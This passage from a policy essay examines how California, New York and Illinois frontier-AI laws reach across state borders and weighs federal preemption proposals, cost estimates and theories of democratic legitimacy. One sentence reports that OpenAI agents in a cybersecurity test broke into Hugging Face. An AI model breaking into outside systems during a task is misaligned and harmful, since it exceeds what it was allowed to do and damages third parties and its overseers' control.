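The main difficulty is finding available chips. Large developers commit their capacity far in advance, and even fast construction takes time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The New Carlisle data center has cost an estimated $39.3 billion and cannot be moved. A state therefore has more leverage over a finished data center than over a proposed one, which could still be built in a neighboring state. The state would lose that leverage if companies came to expect new conditions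 after they had built.

A developer is much less able to escape a law based on sales by moving its training. If the company in San Francisco moved its training from Indiana to Ohio, it would still have the same duties in California, New York and Illinois.

Developers can also divide a training run among several places. Google trained Gemini Ultra, a model it announced in 2023, across multiple data centers. In one common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites combine their corrections to the weights so the copies stay identical. Suppose a company used this method to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, divided equally among four sites in different states. Each site would perform 5 × 10^25 operations, half the statutory threshold. A rule that required each data center to report runs above 10^26 operations would not cover the model unless it made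 the sites add up their work. The frontier laws avoid this problem because they count the developer's total.

### Open weights

State borders matter least for open-weight models, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, change it and run it without the developer's help.

The frontier laws cover only the largest of these models. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold.

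California and Illinois define "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing the weights of a model above the threshold counts as deployment. The developer must therefore publish its transparency report by the time it publishes the weights. A state that wants to require more than a report must also do so before release, because an order to withdraw the model would affect the developer's own website but not the copies people had already made.

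If someone in Nevada downloads a frontier model's weights, removes the safeguards and posts the altered model, California's frontier law probably doesn't cover her, since she only adapted another company's model. The original developer still has to report critical safety incidents, but it may never learn of them because it cannot monitor a model running on other people's computers. If the developer is a foreign company with no office, sales or property in the United States, a state may also have no practical way to collect a fine.

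States still have some control over how most people use such a model. A model with a trillion weights needs several of the most expensive AI chips to run, even when compressed, so ordinary users will mostly rent access from a hosting company. A state could extend its frontier law to these hosts and enforce it against any with customers or property in the state.

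## When one state's law binds people in other states

One state's law may require a developer that sells the same model everywhere to change how it tests that model for all its users. Under the Supreme Court's pork decision, such effects do not by themselves make a state law unconstitutional, but people in the other states had no vote on it. They may also benefit from the law without paying much.

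### One model, one safety process

A company that sells in all fifty states can respond to one state's strict rule in three ways. It can follow the rule everywhere, at a yearly cost K, make a separate version for the strict state, at a cost D, or stop selling there and lose its profit in that state, V. If it cares only about money, it picks the option that costs it least.

Companies have responded to one jurisdiction's strict rules by following them everywhere, making a separate version for that jurisdiction, or withdrawing from it. Many applied the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, worldwide. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expects frontier developers to do the same with the strictest common state standard. For decades, carmakers built some cars in two versions, one for California's emission rules and a "49-state" version for everyone else. When the GDPR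 took effect in 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers.

Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year in a state, and a separate model for that state would cost it $300 million a year. If the state requires a $5 million audit, the company will get the audit, and users everywhere will have an audited model. If the state bans models above 10^26 operations, following the rule everywhere might cost the company $5 billion, so it will offer a smaller model in that state and its best one elsewhere. The company will follow a state's rule nationwide only if that costs no more than the $300 million separate model, so cheap rules spread across state lines more easily than expensive ones.

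A company can extend the duties in the frontier laws to other states at little extra cost, and would find it hard to confine them to one state. It tests a model's weights once, and those weights are the same in Ohio as in California. To run a looser process for Ohio, it would have to pay a second team to test the same model less thoroughly. Once it posts a safety plan online for Californians, Ohioans can read it too.

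OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is a single document meant to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its definition of loss of control includes California's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft). The framework also covers "harmful manipulation", such as election interference, which the EU code addresses and California's law does not. American users therefore get a safety process based partly on the EU code, although OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory.

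A developer can comply with two states' laws by following the stricter one only if doing so also satisfies the other, as meeting a short reporting deadline also meets a longer one. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), advises developers to build one program around the shortest deadlines. But if one state required models to refuse questions about engineering viruses and another forbade them to refuse those questions from university researchers, no single model could comply with both laws. The three frontier laws contain no such conflict.

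### Have three states set a national standard?

Davis Wright Tremaine and Crowell & Moring both think a state's AI law can have effects beyond its borders. Law firms sell advice on complying with such laws, so they have some reason to stress their reach. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* makes the claim only about SB 53, because most major AI companies operate in California. OpenAI likes the idea too. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, describes "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard that Congress can then adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Springfield while Illinois was considering its bill, according to Capitol News Illinois.

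The claim is true of some duties and not of others.

| Duty | What people in other states get from it |
|---|---|
| Published safety plan and transparency report | The full public text, and any precautions the company takes because of it |
| Incident report | Any repair the company makes, but their own officials do not receive the report |
| Confidential summary of internal risks | No information |
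| Audit, from 2028 | The published summary, and any repair |
| Whistleblower protection | Warnings from employees in the states that protect them |

People elsewhere also depend on three attorneys general to enforce these duties and three legislatures to keep them in law. If California repealed SB 53, a Texan would have no one to complain to. A national standard in the ordinary sense would give federal officials or every state some power to enforce it.

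*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes between companies following one jurisdiction's rules elsewhere and governments copying those rules. The copying is easy to see, since New York and Illinois took much of the text of their laws from California's. Showing that a state law affects what companies do elsewhere would require finding a precaution that a company takes in Ohio, for example, and would not have taken without that law.

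CSIS doubts that one jurisdiction exported its rules to the others, and thinks that laws and company practice developed together from 2023 to 2025, with many of the same people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Outside California, the laws' main effect may be to stop companies from quietly dropping the safety plans they were already publishing. Illinois's audit requirement will be a better test of one state's influence in 2028, because no other state requires an audit.

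### A rule without a vote

In McConnell's example of two states that disagree about a ban, separate laws please 130 of 200 people. If State A's ban governs both states, it pleases 70 people in A and 40 in B, or 110 in total, the same number as a national ban. But the people of State B take part in a national vote, even though most of them lose, and they have no vote on State A's law.

The outcome can also be worse than that of a national vote. Suppose State A has 10 people, 7 of whom want the ban, and State B has 190, 76 of whom want it. A national vote would reject the ban by 117 to 83. If A's law governs both states, 7 people have imposed it on everyone. A company would leave a state of 10 people, but leaving California would be much harder.

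The economist Wallace Oates set out the standard case for local decisions in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem concerns a public service that benefits only people in the place that provides it, and that local governments can provide as cheaply as the national government. If each place provides the efficient amount for its own residents, the result is at least as good as any uniform national amount, and better if the efficient amounts differ between places. Each place could have chosen the uniform amount, so it loses nothing by choosing the amount that suits it best.

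That reasoning holds only if one state's choice does not affect the others. Suppose two equally large states would do best with rules of strictness 2 and 6, and each state's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness it faces and its ideal.

| Arrangement | Mild state's rule | Strict state's rule | Mild state's loss | Strict state's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state follows its own rule | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
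| National compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Strict state's rule governs both | 6 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| No rule anywhere | 0 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |

Oates's theorem is about the first two rows. If developers have only one safety process, the first row is not available, and a national compromise is better than letting the strict state decide. But Congress has not passed a compromise, so the relevant comparison may be between the last two rows. The strict state's rule cuts the total loss from 40 to 16 but raises the mild state's loss from 4 to 16. As in Dev's complaint, people in the mild state would have been better off with no rule.

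### Who benefits and who pays

Let B be the benefit of a rule to the whole country and C its cost. A state receives a share s of the benefit and bears a share c of the cost. If its legislature counts only its own residents, it will adopt the rule when

sB > cC

The country gains when B > C. The two tests are sure to agree only if s and c are equal, and for frontier models they may be far apart. A catastrophe could strike anywhere, so a state's share of the benefit roughly follows its population. Its share of the cost depends more on where the developers are. Here are two invented cases:

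| | State with most of the developers | State with few developers |
|---|---|---|
| National benefit, B | 100 | 30 |
| National cost, C | 60 | 60 |
| State's share of benefit, s | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| State's share of cost, c | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Benefit to the state, sB | 12 | 1.8 |
| Cost to the state, cC | 42 | 1.2 |
| State's decision | Declines | Adopts |
| Net effect of the rule on the country | +40 | −30 |

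The first state, which resembles California, rejects a rule with a net benefit of 40 because it would lose 30 while other states gained 70. Those states could have paid it to accept the rule, but states don't ordinarily pay each other to pass laws. The second state gains 0.6 from a rule that makes everyone else lose 30.6.

Dividing a state's share of the costs (c) by its share of the benefits (s) shows how biased it is for or against a rule. The first state acts only if the rule's total benefits are almost six times its total costs, while the second acts if the benefits are more than a third of the costs. Illinois lowers its share of the costs further by making developers pay to administer its act.

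Critics of state AI laws worry mostly about the second case. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation of technology, told Reason that "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment", and gave the example of a California privacy regulation on automated decisions. The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* similarly objects to a California bill on software used for decisions such as hiring. Such laws burden employers and hospitals across the country, so California bears a smaller share of their cost than it does of the cost of a frontier law.

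### Estimates of the cost

The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster economic growth.

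CCIA took its growth figure from a Penn Wharton projection that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI, not of removing state laws, but CCIA's table credits preemption with the entire gain. This implies that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. If those laws would instead cost the country a tenth of the gain, the tax figure would be about $56 billion. CCIA economist Wagener, who wrote the analysis, has also published an estimate of up to $269 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

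The estimate also has little bearing on frontier laws. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, using data last updated that July, before any of the three frontier laws existed.

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), staff members at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, warn that rules like Colorado's 2024 act could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs nationwide by 2030. Their estimate assumes that the 1 percent fall in productivity another group projected for Colorado would occur in every state. Colorado's act, since repealed, covered thousands of businesses that use AI. A law that covers perhaps a dozen developers cannot have a comparable effect through paperwork alone.

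In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several language models how long a developer would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act, which still required audits. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart opposed the bill and presented the numbers as a warning. But at an assumed $150 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $420,000, or less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

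Official figures for the cost of AI rules are shaky. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a reporting rule for advanced models that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. The Chamber, CCIA and another trade group, TechNet, called that far too low. Rinehart used an odd method to estimate the cost, asking three chatbots whose makers would all be subject to a rule of this kind. ChatGPT put the first year at 280 hours, Grok at 380 and Claude at 1,140.

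By contrast, the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* calls the costs "trivial for trillion dollar companies". The essay appears on the Senate's website, and the Senate is defending its own power to regulate. None of these figures includes the cost of delaying a model, which nobody has estimated well and which could exceed the cost of all the paperwork.

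### Why California legislated

California has most of the developers, so on the formula above it should have been reluctant. One explanation is that SB 53 costs very little. Suppose a dozen companies each spend Rinehart's highest figure, for a total of about $5 million a year. If Californians bear 70 percent of that and receive 12 percent of the benefit, the law is worth having for them once it does about $29 million of good nationally:

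0.7 × $5 million ÷ 0.12 ≈ $29 million

A law would do that much good if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. A legislator could think that possible without being very worried about AI.

The formula is also consistent with Newsom's veto of the stricter SB 1047, though he gave a different reason. He said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

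California's share of the cost may also be lower than its share of head offices suggests, because shareholders and customers live all over the country. If half the cost fell on shareholders and customers in proportion to population, and Californians bore 70 percent of the other half, California's total share would be 41 percent, and the state would act once benefits were 3.4 times costs.

Legislators may also value influence for its own sake. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions with the greatest capacity to bind frontier developers. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* compares SB 53 with California's vehicle emission and privacy rules, which became national benchmarks. A governor who hopes to set such a benchmark counts its effects elsewhere as a benefit, which the formula omits.

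Illinois fits the formula better because it has few developers and adopted the audit that California had dropped. But New York, which also has few head offices, dropped its audit too. The Illinois sponsors did not say they were shifting costs to California. According to the law firm Akerman, Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, said that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that such laws made federal action more likely.

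### Who is the public of a state law?

Public justification requires reasons for every member of the public, but when a law reaches beyond its state, "the public" could mean several different groups. Suppose Dev now lives in Texas and owns a frontier developer that sells to Californians. Cleo also lives in Texas and only uses chatbots. California enacts an audit requirement (A), which both rank below no rule (N).

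The simplest answer is that California's public is its residents, so neither Dev's objection nor Cleo's counts. The law could then be justified if every Californian had sufficient reason to accept it, although a state with 30 million adults almost certainly contains someone who agrees with Dev. But this answer makes it easy to exploit outsiders. In the second invented case above, every resident might have reason to accept a rule that costs the rest of the country 30.6, because the rest of the country pays.

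A second answer is that the public includes everyone subject to the law. Da Silva calls this the all-subjected principle and quotes the philosopher Arash Abizadeh, who holds that people subject to political rule must have a democratic say in it. The principle suits public justification, which is a demand about coercion. Dev belongs to the public because California threatens Dev's company with penalties, but Cleo does not because she faces no such threat.

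Taken literally, though, the principle would also deny most Californians a vote, because a frontier law places no duties on them. Developers would be left to vote on their own regulation. To avoid this, the principle's defenders can include everyone who lives under the state's legal system as a whole, and add outsiders like Dev only for the laws that bind them. On Gaus's test, Dev, who is in Texas, can then defeat California's audit requirement.

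California could answer that Dev chose to do business there. A tourist who drives in Los Angeles must obey the speed limit even though she didn't vote on it, and few people think this is unfair to her. Dev would give up far more than a tourist by staying away, but the comparison is still fair for a model he sells to Californians, though not for one that his staff use only inside their Texas offices.

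The third answer includes everyone the law affects. Cleo now has a say, because the audit may raise the price of her chatbot or delay the next one. So do people far from Texas. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who takes part. To avoid this circularity, he included everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote.

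By that standard, California's audit is illegitimate, but so is a federal audit, because a German nurse who uses the same model cannot vote for Congress. A decision not to regulate developers would be illegitimate too. Congress comes closer to meeting the standard than California does, since it represents more of the people affected.

Da Silva tries to defend local decisions against this result. Even Goodin accepts that those most affected should sometimes decide, and a vote counts for more among 1,000 people than among 100,000. Da Silva therefore wants everyone affected to have some influence at a higher level and those most affected to have more at a lower one. In his example, a fishing quota in Maine directly affects Maine's fishers, matters less to those in Massachusetts and Nova Scotia, and may slightly change what Californians eat. Maine has a good claim to set the quota if direct effects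 are the only ones that count.

No state has the special stake in frontier models that Maine has in its fish. A catastrophe threatens a Texan about as much as a Californian. California stands out only because so many developers and their employees are there, so Da Silva's principle would give extra weight to the people who have the most to lose from regulation. He also says that a government that lacks the capacity to handle a subject should not control it, and that smaller units can help carry out a national decision. For frontier models, his argument seems to favor a federal rule that states help enforce.

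### When a state has no rules

A state can also affect people in other states by choosing not to regulate. If Texas doesn't regulate developers and a model trained there helps someone attack a hospital in Chicago, the attack would harm patients who had no vote in Texas. The danger can also extend beyond a developer's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

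Under the all-affected principle, this case is like the others, so people in Illinois should have some say over Texas's inaction. The all-subjected principle gives them no say, because Texas is not coercing anyone in Illinois. Since it gives Dev a say in California's law but gives the patients no say over Texas's lack of one, it amounts to the presumption of liberty.

American courts have not always favored the state that declines to regulate. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an order against two Tennessee smelters whose fumes were destroying its forests and crops. Chilson's metaphor of escaping fumes can therefore be used against unregulated developers as well as against California. But in *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906), Missouri lost a suit over Chicago's sewage because it could not prove that the sewage was spreading typhoid. Anyone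 who complained about an unregulated model before it had hurt someone would be closer to Missouri's position than Georgia's.

One state's rule can partly make up for another's inaction. A Texas developer that sells to Californians must follow SB 53, and Texans benefit. People in Illinois who welcome this kind of protection can't consistently deny that Texans may complain about the burden it imposes. Because both the protection and the burden cross state borders, the size of each matters.

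### Disclosure, audits and bans

The duty to publish safety plans is the easiest to defend to people in other states. A Texan can read the plans published under California law for free, and doing so takes nothing from other readers. If she finds them useless, the requirement has cost her a few cents at most. Texas can still require more. A plan could reveal a weakness to an attacker, but developers are allowed to remove such details.

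Audits place greater demands on companies outside the state. If an auditor finds a weak safeguard, repairing it helps users everywhere, but so far nobody knows how often audits will lead to such repairs. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, told Illinois lawmakers that companies would have to open sensitive systems to "untested auditors", according to Akerman. The group has an obvious interest, but its concern is reasonable because a leak from an auditor in Chicago could do harm anywhere. CCIA wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. Because the act delays audits until 2028, the state has time to address part of that objection.

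A state's ban gives people elsewhere the strongest ground for complaint if its effects reach them, and much less if they don't. If a developer withdraws its largest model from Illinois, Texans lose only the research that the lost revenue might have paid for. If California's ban led a developer to stop making such models, people across the country would lose whatever the models could have done for them, including any medicines. People in other states who fear the models would be safer, but they too would have had no vote on the ban.

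Several proposals fall between audits and bans. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, urges other states to set substantive standards for safety plans, so that a company could no longer satisfy the law with a weak one. This would fix a defect in the present laws, but it would also let one state decide how much risk from a model is acceptable for everyone who uses it. Lehane objects to states making national security decisions for the whole country, and thinks federal experts with access to classified information should conduct the most technical reviews. His company, OpenAI, would benefit from facing one reviewer instead of fifty. But the objection also follows from the arithmetic above, because a state with 4 percent of the population would be weighing 4 percent of the danger against burdens that fall almost entirely on others.

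## Whether Congress or the President may stop the states

A federal law that forbids states to regulate frontier models is itself a national rule about those models. Congress may seem the right body to pass such a law if one state's rules can shape a model that people use in all fifty states. But anyone who claims that Americans disagree too deeply about AI for any national rule on frontier models to be publicly justified has to explain why this law would be an exception.

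Suppose a senator votes against a national duty to publish safety plans because people like Dev have good reason to reject it. The same senator then votes to stop every state from requiring safety plans. Ana has good reason to reject that law, so by the senator's own standard her objection should defeat it. If the senator no longer requires unanimity, Dev's objection doesn't defeat the national duty either, and Congress could enact that duty instead of only stopping the states.

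Some defenders of state laws have a similar problem, because they cannot consistently argue that states may act because no national rule can be justified and also ask Congress for a national minimum. Those who want a minimum have to argue that Congress could justify a rule but has failed to pass one, which makes the state laws a stopgap.

### Does a ban only remove coercion?

A supporter of the ban can reply that only coercive laws need public justification, and a ban on state rules coerces nobody because it threatens no person or company with a penalty. It returns developers to having no frontier law (N), which needs no defense under the presumption of liberty. Each large state also almost certainly contains someone who shares Dev's views, so the state laws were already unjustified on Gaus's test. When a federal court strikes down a state's censorship law, nobody asks whether the state's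 majority had reason to accept the ruling.

The comparison with censorship is weaker than it looks, because the First Amendment stops both Congress and the states from censoring, whereas a ban on state frontier laws would leave Congress free to require the same safety plans a year later. The ban would settle only who may regulate developers. It would also displace even a law that every resident of a state had reason to accept, so removing unjustified coercion can't be its whole purpose.

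The ban also takes some lawmaking power from people. Today a voter in Illinois can help elect legislators who will keep or strengthen the audit. Under a ban she could not, although she would face no penalty. If Congress abolished school board elections in Chicago, parents would face no penalty either, but they would still expect a reason. Gaus thought that inequalities of lawmaking power needed conclusive justification, and a ban at least takes the same power from everybody. But the loss matters more to Ana, for whom that power was the best chance of protection, than to Dev, who had no wish to use it.

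The dispute then depends on which arrangement is the baseline. If developers follow Illinois's audit rule everywhere from 2028, the present arrangement amounts to a national audit (A). A ban would replace A with N, which Cleo and Dev prefer and Ana and Ben do not. Ana can veto the ban if the baseline is the present arrangement, while Dev can veto the state laws if it is N. A supporter of the ban can fairly say that an unjustified law should not become the baseline just because a legislature enacted it. But the case for N as the baseline was already in doubt where one person's liberty puts another person's life at risk, and the case for the ban is in doubt for the same reason.

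*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) is also a problem for the reply. A federal statute barred states from authorizing sports betting, and the Supreme Court struck it down because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell state legislatures which laws to pass. The Court distinguished that statute from the federal law that stops states from regulating airline fares, which it read as giving airlines a right to set their own fares. A ban on state AI rules would probably survive if a court read it the same way, as giving developers a right to build models free of state rules. But its supporters could then no longer say that it concerns only governments, because it would give developers a legal right against everyone else, including the people who bear the risk.

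On Christiano's view, a majority in Congress may bar the states from regulating frontier models, and Ana must accept that result just as Dev must accept a safety-plan law that wins the vote. But Congress has not voted for such a ban, and Christiano's view offers little support to a President who acts without Congress.

### Seven federal measures

| Measure | State rules it would displace | What it would put in their place | Position in early December 2026 |
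|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | AI laws in general | Nothing | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1, on July 1, 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | None directly; it uses lawsuits and funding against "onerous" laws | Nothing | The task force exists, but no court has struck down a state AI law at its request |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Rules on AI development | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | A request to Congress |
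| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Rules specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | The sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FTC policy statement (July 2026) | Laws that the agency thinks conflict with federal law | Nothing new | A proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Stronger versions of the same duties, and emergency orders | In a House committee |
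| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Only weaker state rules | A federal minimum | An outline without full text |

The moratorium was the purest of the proposed bans on state AI regulation. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, explains that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas put it in a budget bill that would have taken funding from states that enforced AI regulations. Fellow Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee offered the amendment to remove it, which passed 99 to 1. That vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. By September he was calling the idea "not at all dead".

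Republican lawmakers revived it that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. After that attempt also failed, they planned in March 2026 to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. Andrew Lister's worry about packages applies here, because a parent might think a ban on state frontier laws worse than nothing and still prefer the combined bill to no new protection for children. Her objection to the ban would count if Congress voted on it separately.

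### What the President can do alone

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's review was still stalled that spring, along with related steps at two other agencies, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

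The task force can only ask judges to apply existing law, and Colorado's legislature rewrote the act the task force had challenged before any court ruled. The administration can pressure states more directly through funding. BEAD is a $42.5 billion federal program for expanding broadband, and the order makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for the part of its funding that isn't for building networks.

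Congress may attach conditions to federal grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress had coerced states by threatening to withhold all of their Medicaid money, more than a tenth of a state's budget. California's whole BEAD broadband allocation, about $1.9 billion, is less than 1 percent of the state's annual budget, so a court would probably not find a threat to withhold it coercive.

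A better objection is that a President who adds this condition is using a power the Constitution gives to Congress. Congress created BEAD to expand internet access and did not make the money depend on a state's AI laws. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Even an unlawful condition can work for a while, because a legislator who fears losing the money may drop a bill before a court rules.

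The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on its policy statement. The draft describes a law like Colorado's original act as preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A state law that conflicts with a federal scheme is preempted almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether the FTC has such a scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which Butler directs, told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law at all. In the executive order, the President had asked the FTC to address state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful output. The frontier laws do not regulate the content of a model's output, so the statement would barely affect them even if courts accepted it.

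The White House's framework of March 20 only asks Congress to act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), it proposes that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or punish developers when other people use their products unlawfully. States would keep their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection, and control over where data centers go. A state could therefore refuse land for a data center but not require a safety plan from the company that trains models there.

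Republican states would also lose laws. Texas forbids companies from developing AI that encourages suicide or crime. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told the Associated Press that a federal law of this kind could override parts of the Texas code and leave others in force (*White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the framework as a response to "50 different state regulatory regimes" that could make America lose its lead in AI. That number is an exaggeration for frontier laws, since only three states have one and the three are much alike. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung, now speaking for the think tank TechFreedom, warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adopting different laws. This is a better argument for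 acting early. A company that has built its compliance staff around the Illinois audit will have more to lose from preemption in 2029 than it does now, as will a legislator who is proud of the audit.

### The White House and Utah

The administration has also tried to stop state bills before they become law. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, used the same 10^26 threshold as California's law. It would have required safety plans, incident reports, and a child protection plan for the most popular chatbots that children might use. It would also have given employees who reported problems a right to sue.

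On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill, which it called "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee backed the bill unanimously but that it died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it, which may be another description of the same outcome. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but does not show that the bill would otherwise have passed. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary for a state Senate seat by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, so defying the White House evidently did not hurt him much with Republican voters in his district.

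Such a letter is not legally binding. The President may try to persuade a state legislature, just as OpenAI may lobby Illinois legislators. But someone who objects to the result has little to challenge, whereas a court can review a federal statute and voters can see who voted for it. When a bill fails after a private conversation, a Utahn who wanted safety plans can't easily tell whether her state senators thought the bill was unwise or feared losing federal favor.

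Fiefia was also one of 203 lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter on June 16 against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" to attack other state laws. Their fear is reasonable, because it is hard to separate rules on developing a model from rules on using it. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage suicide governs how the product behaves with users, but a developer may have to retrain the model to comply. The developer's lawyers could then argue that the rule regulates development.

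The legislators' strongest argument is about timing. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December discussion in Washington. A state can respond to a new danger within one legislative session, while a freeze would leave only Congress able to respond.

### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

The Great American AI Act draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, would have replaced state duties with federal ones. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could have cost up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that these provisions borrow heavily from the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

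The draft would have suspended more state law than it replaced with federal rules. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it covered all state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and Trahan's office said that these included California's AB 2013 on training data and parts of a law on labeling AI-generated content. Neither of these laws is about catastrophic risk.

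Safety groups therefore liked the draft's duties but objected to how much state law it would displace. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but "net-negative as written" because of that displacement. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn the states' current minimum into a federal maximum. He thought Congress had a poor record of regulating technology and that the states had served as the backstop.

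Supporters included two large software and technology trade associations (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana argued that fifty different laws would make America fall behind China (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). She also pointed out that the draft let states keep protecting children.

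After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the preemption in the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is more critical.

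*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, goes further than any state law in several respects. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. State attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and sue violators, so a Texan who now depends on officials in California could ask her own attorney general to act.

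The largest developers would also need a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough, whereas Illinois's auditor checks whether a company followed its plan. Under the bill, precautions would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $100 billion. On the natural reading of the definition, the precautions suffice if the remaining chance of that catastrophe is below

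$10 billion ÷ $100 billion = 10 percent

Ana would be appalled that a 9 percent chance could pass. Dev, who expects far more than $10 billion in benefits, might think the limit too strict. By passing this bill, Congress would have left their disagreement for a federally licensed private organization to settle and stopped the states from asking a different question.

### What would fall between the laws

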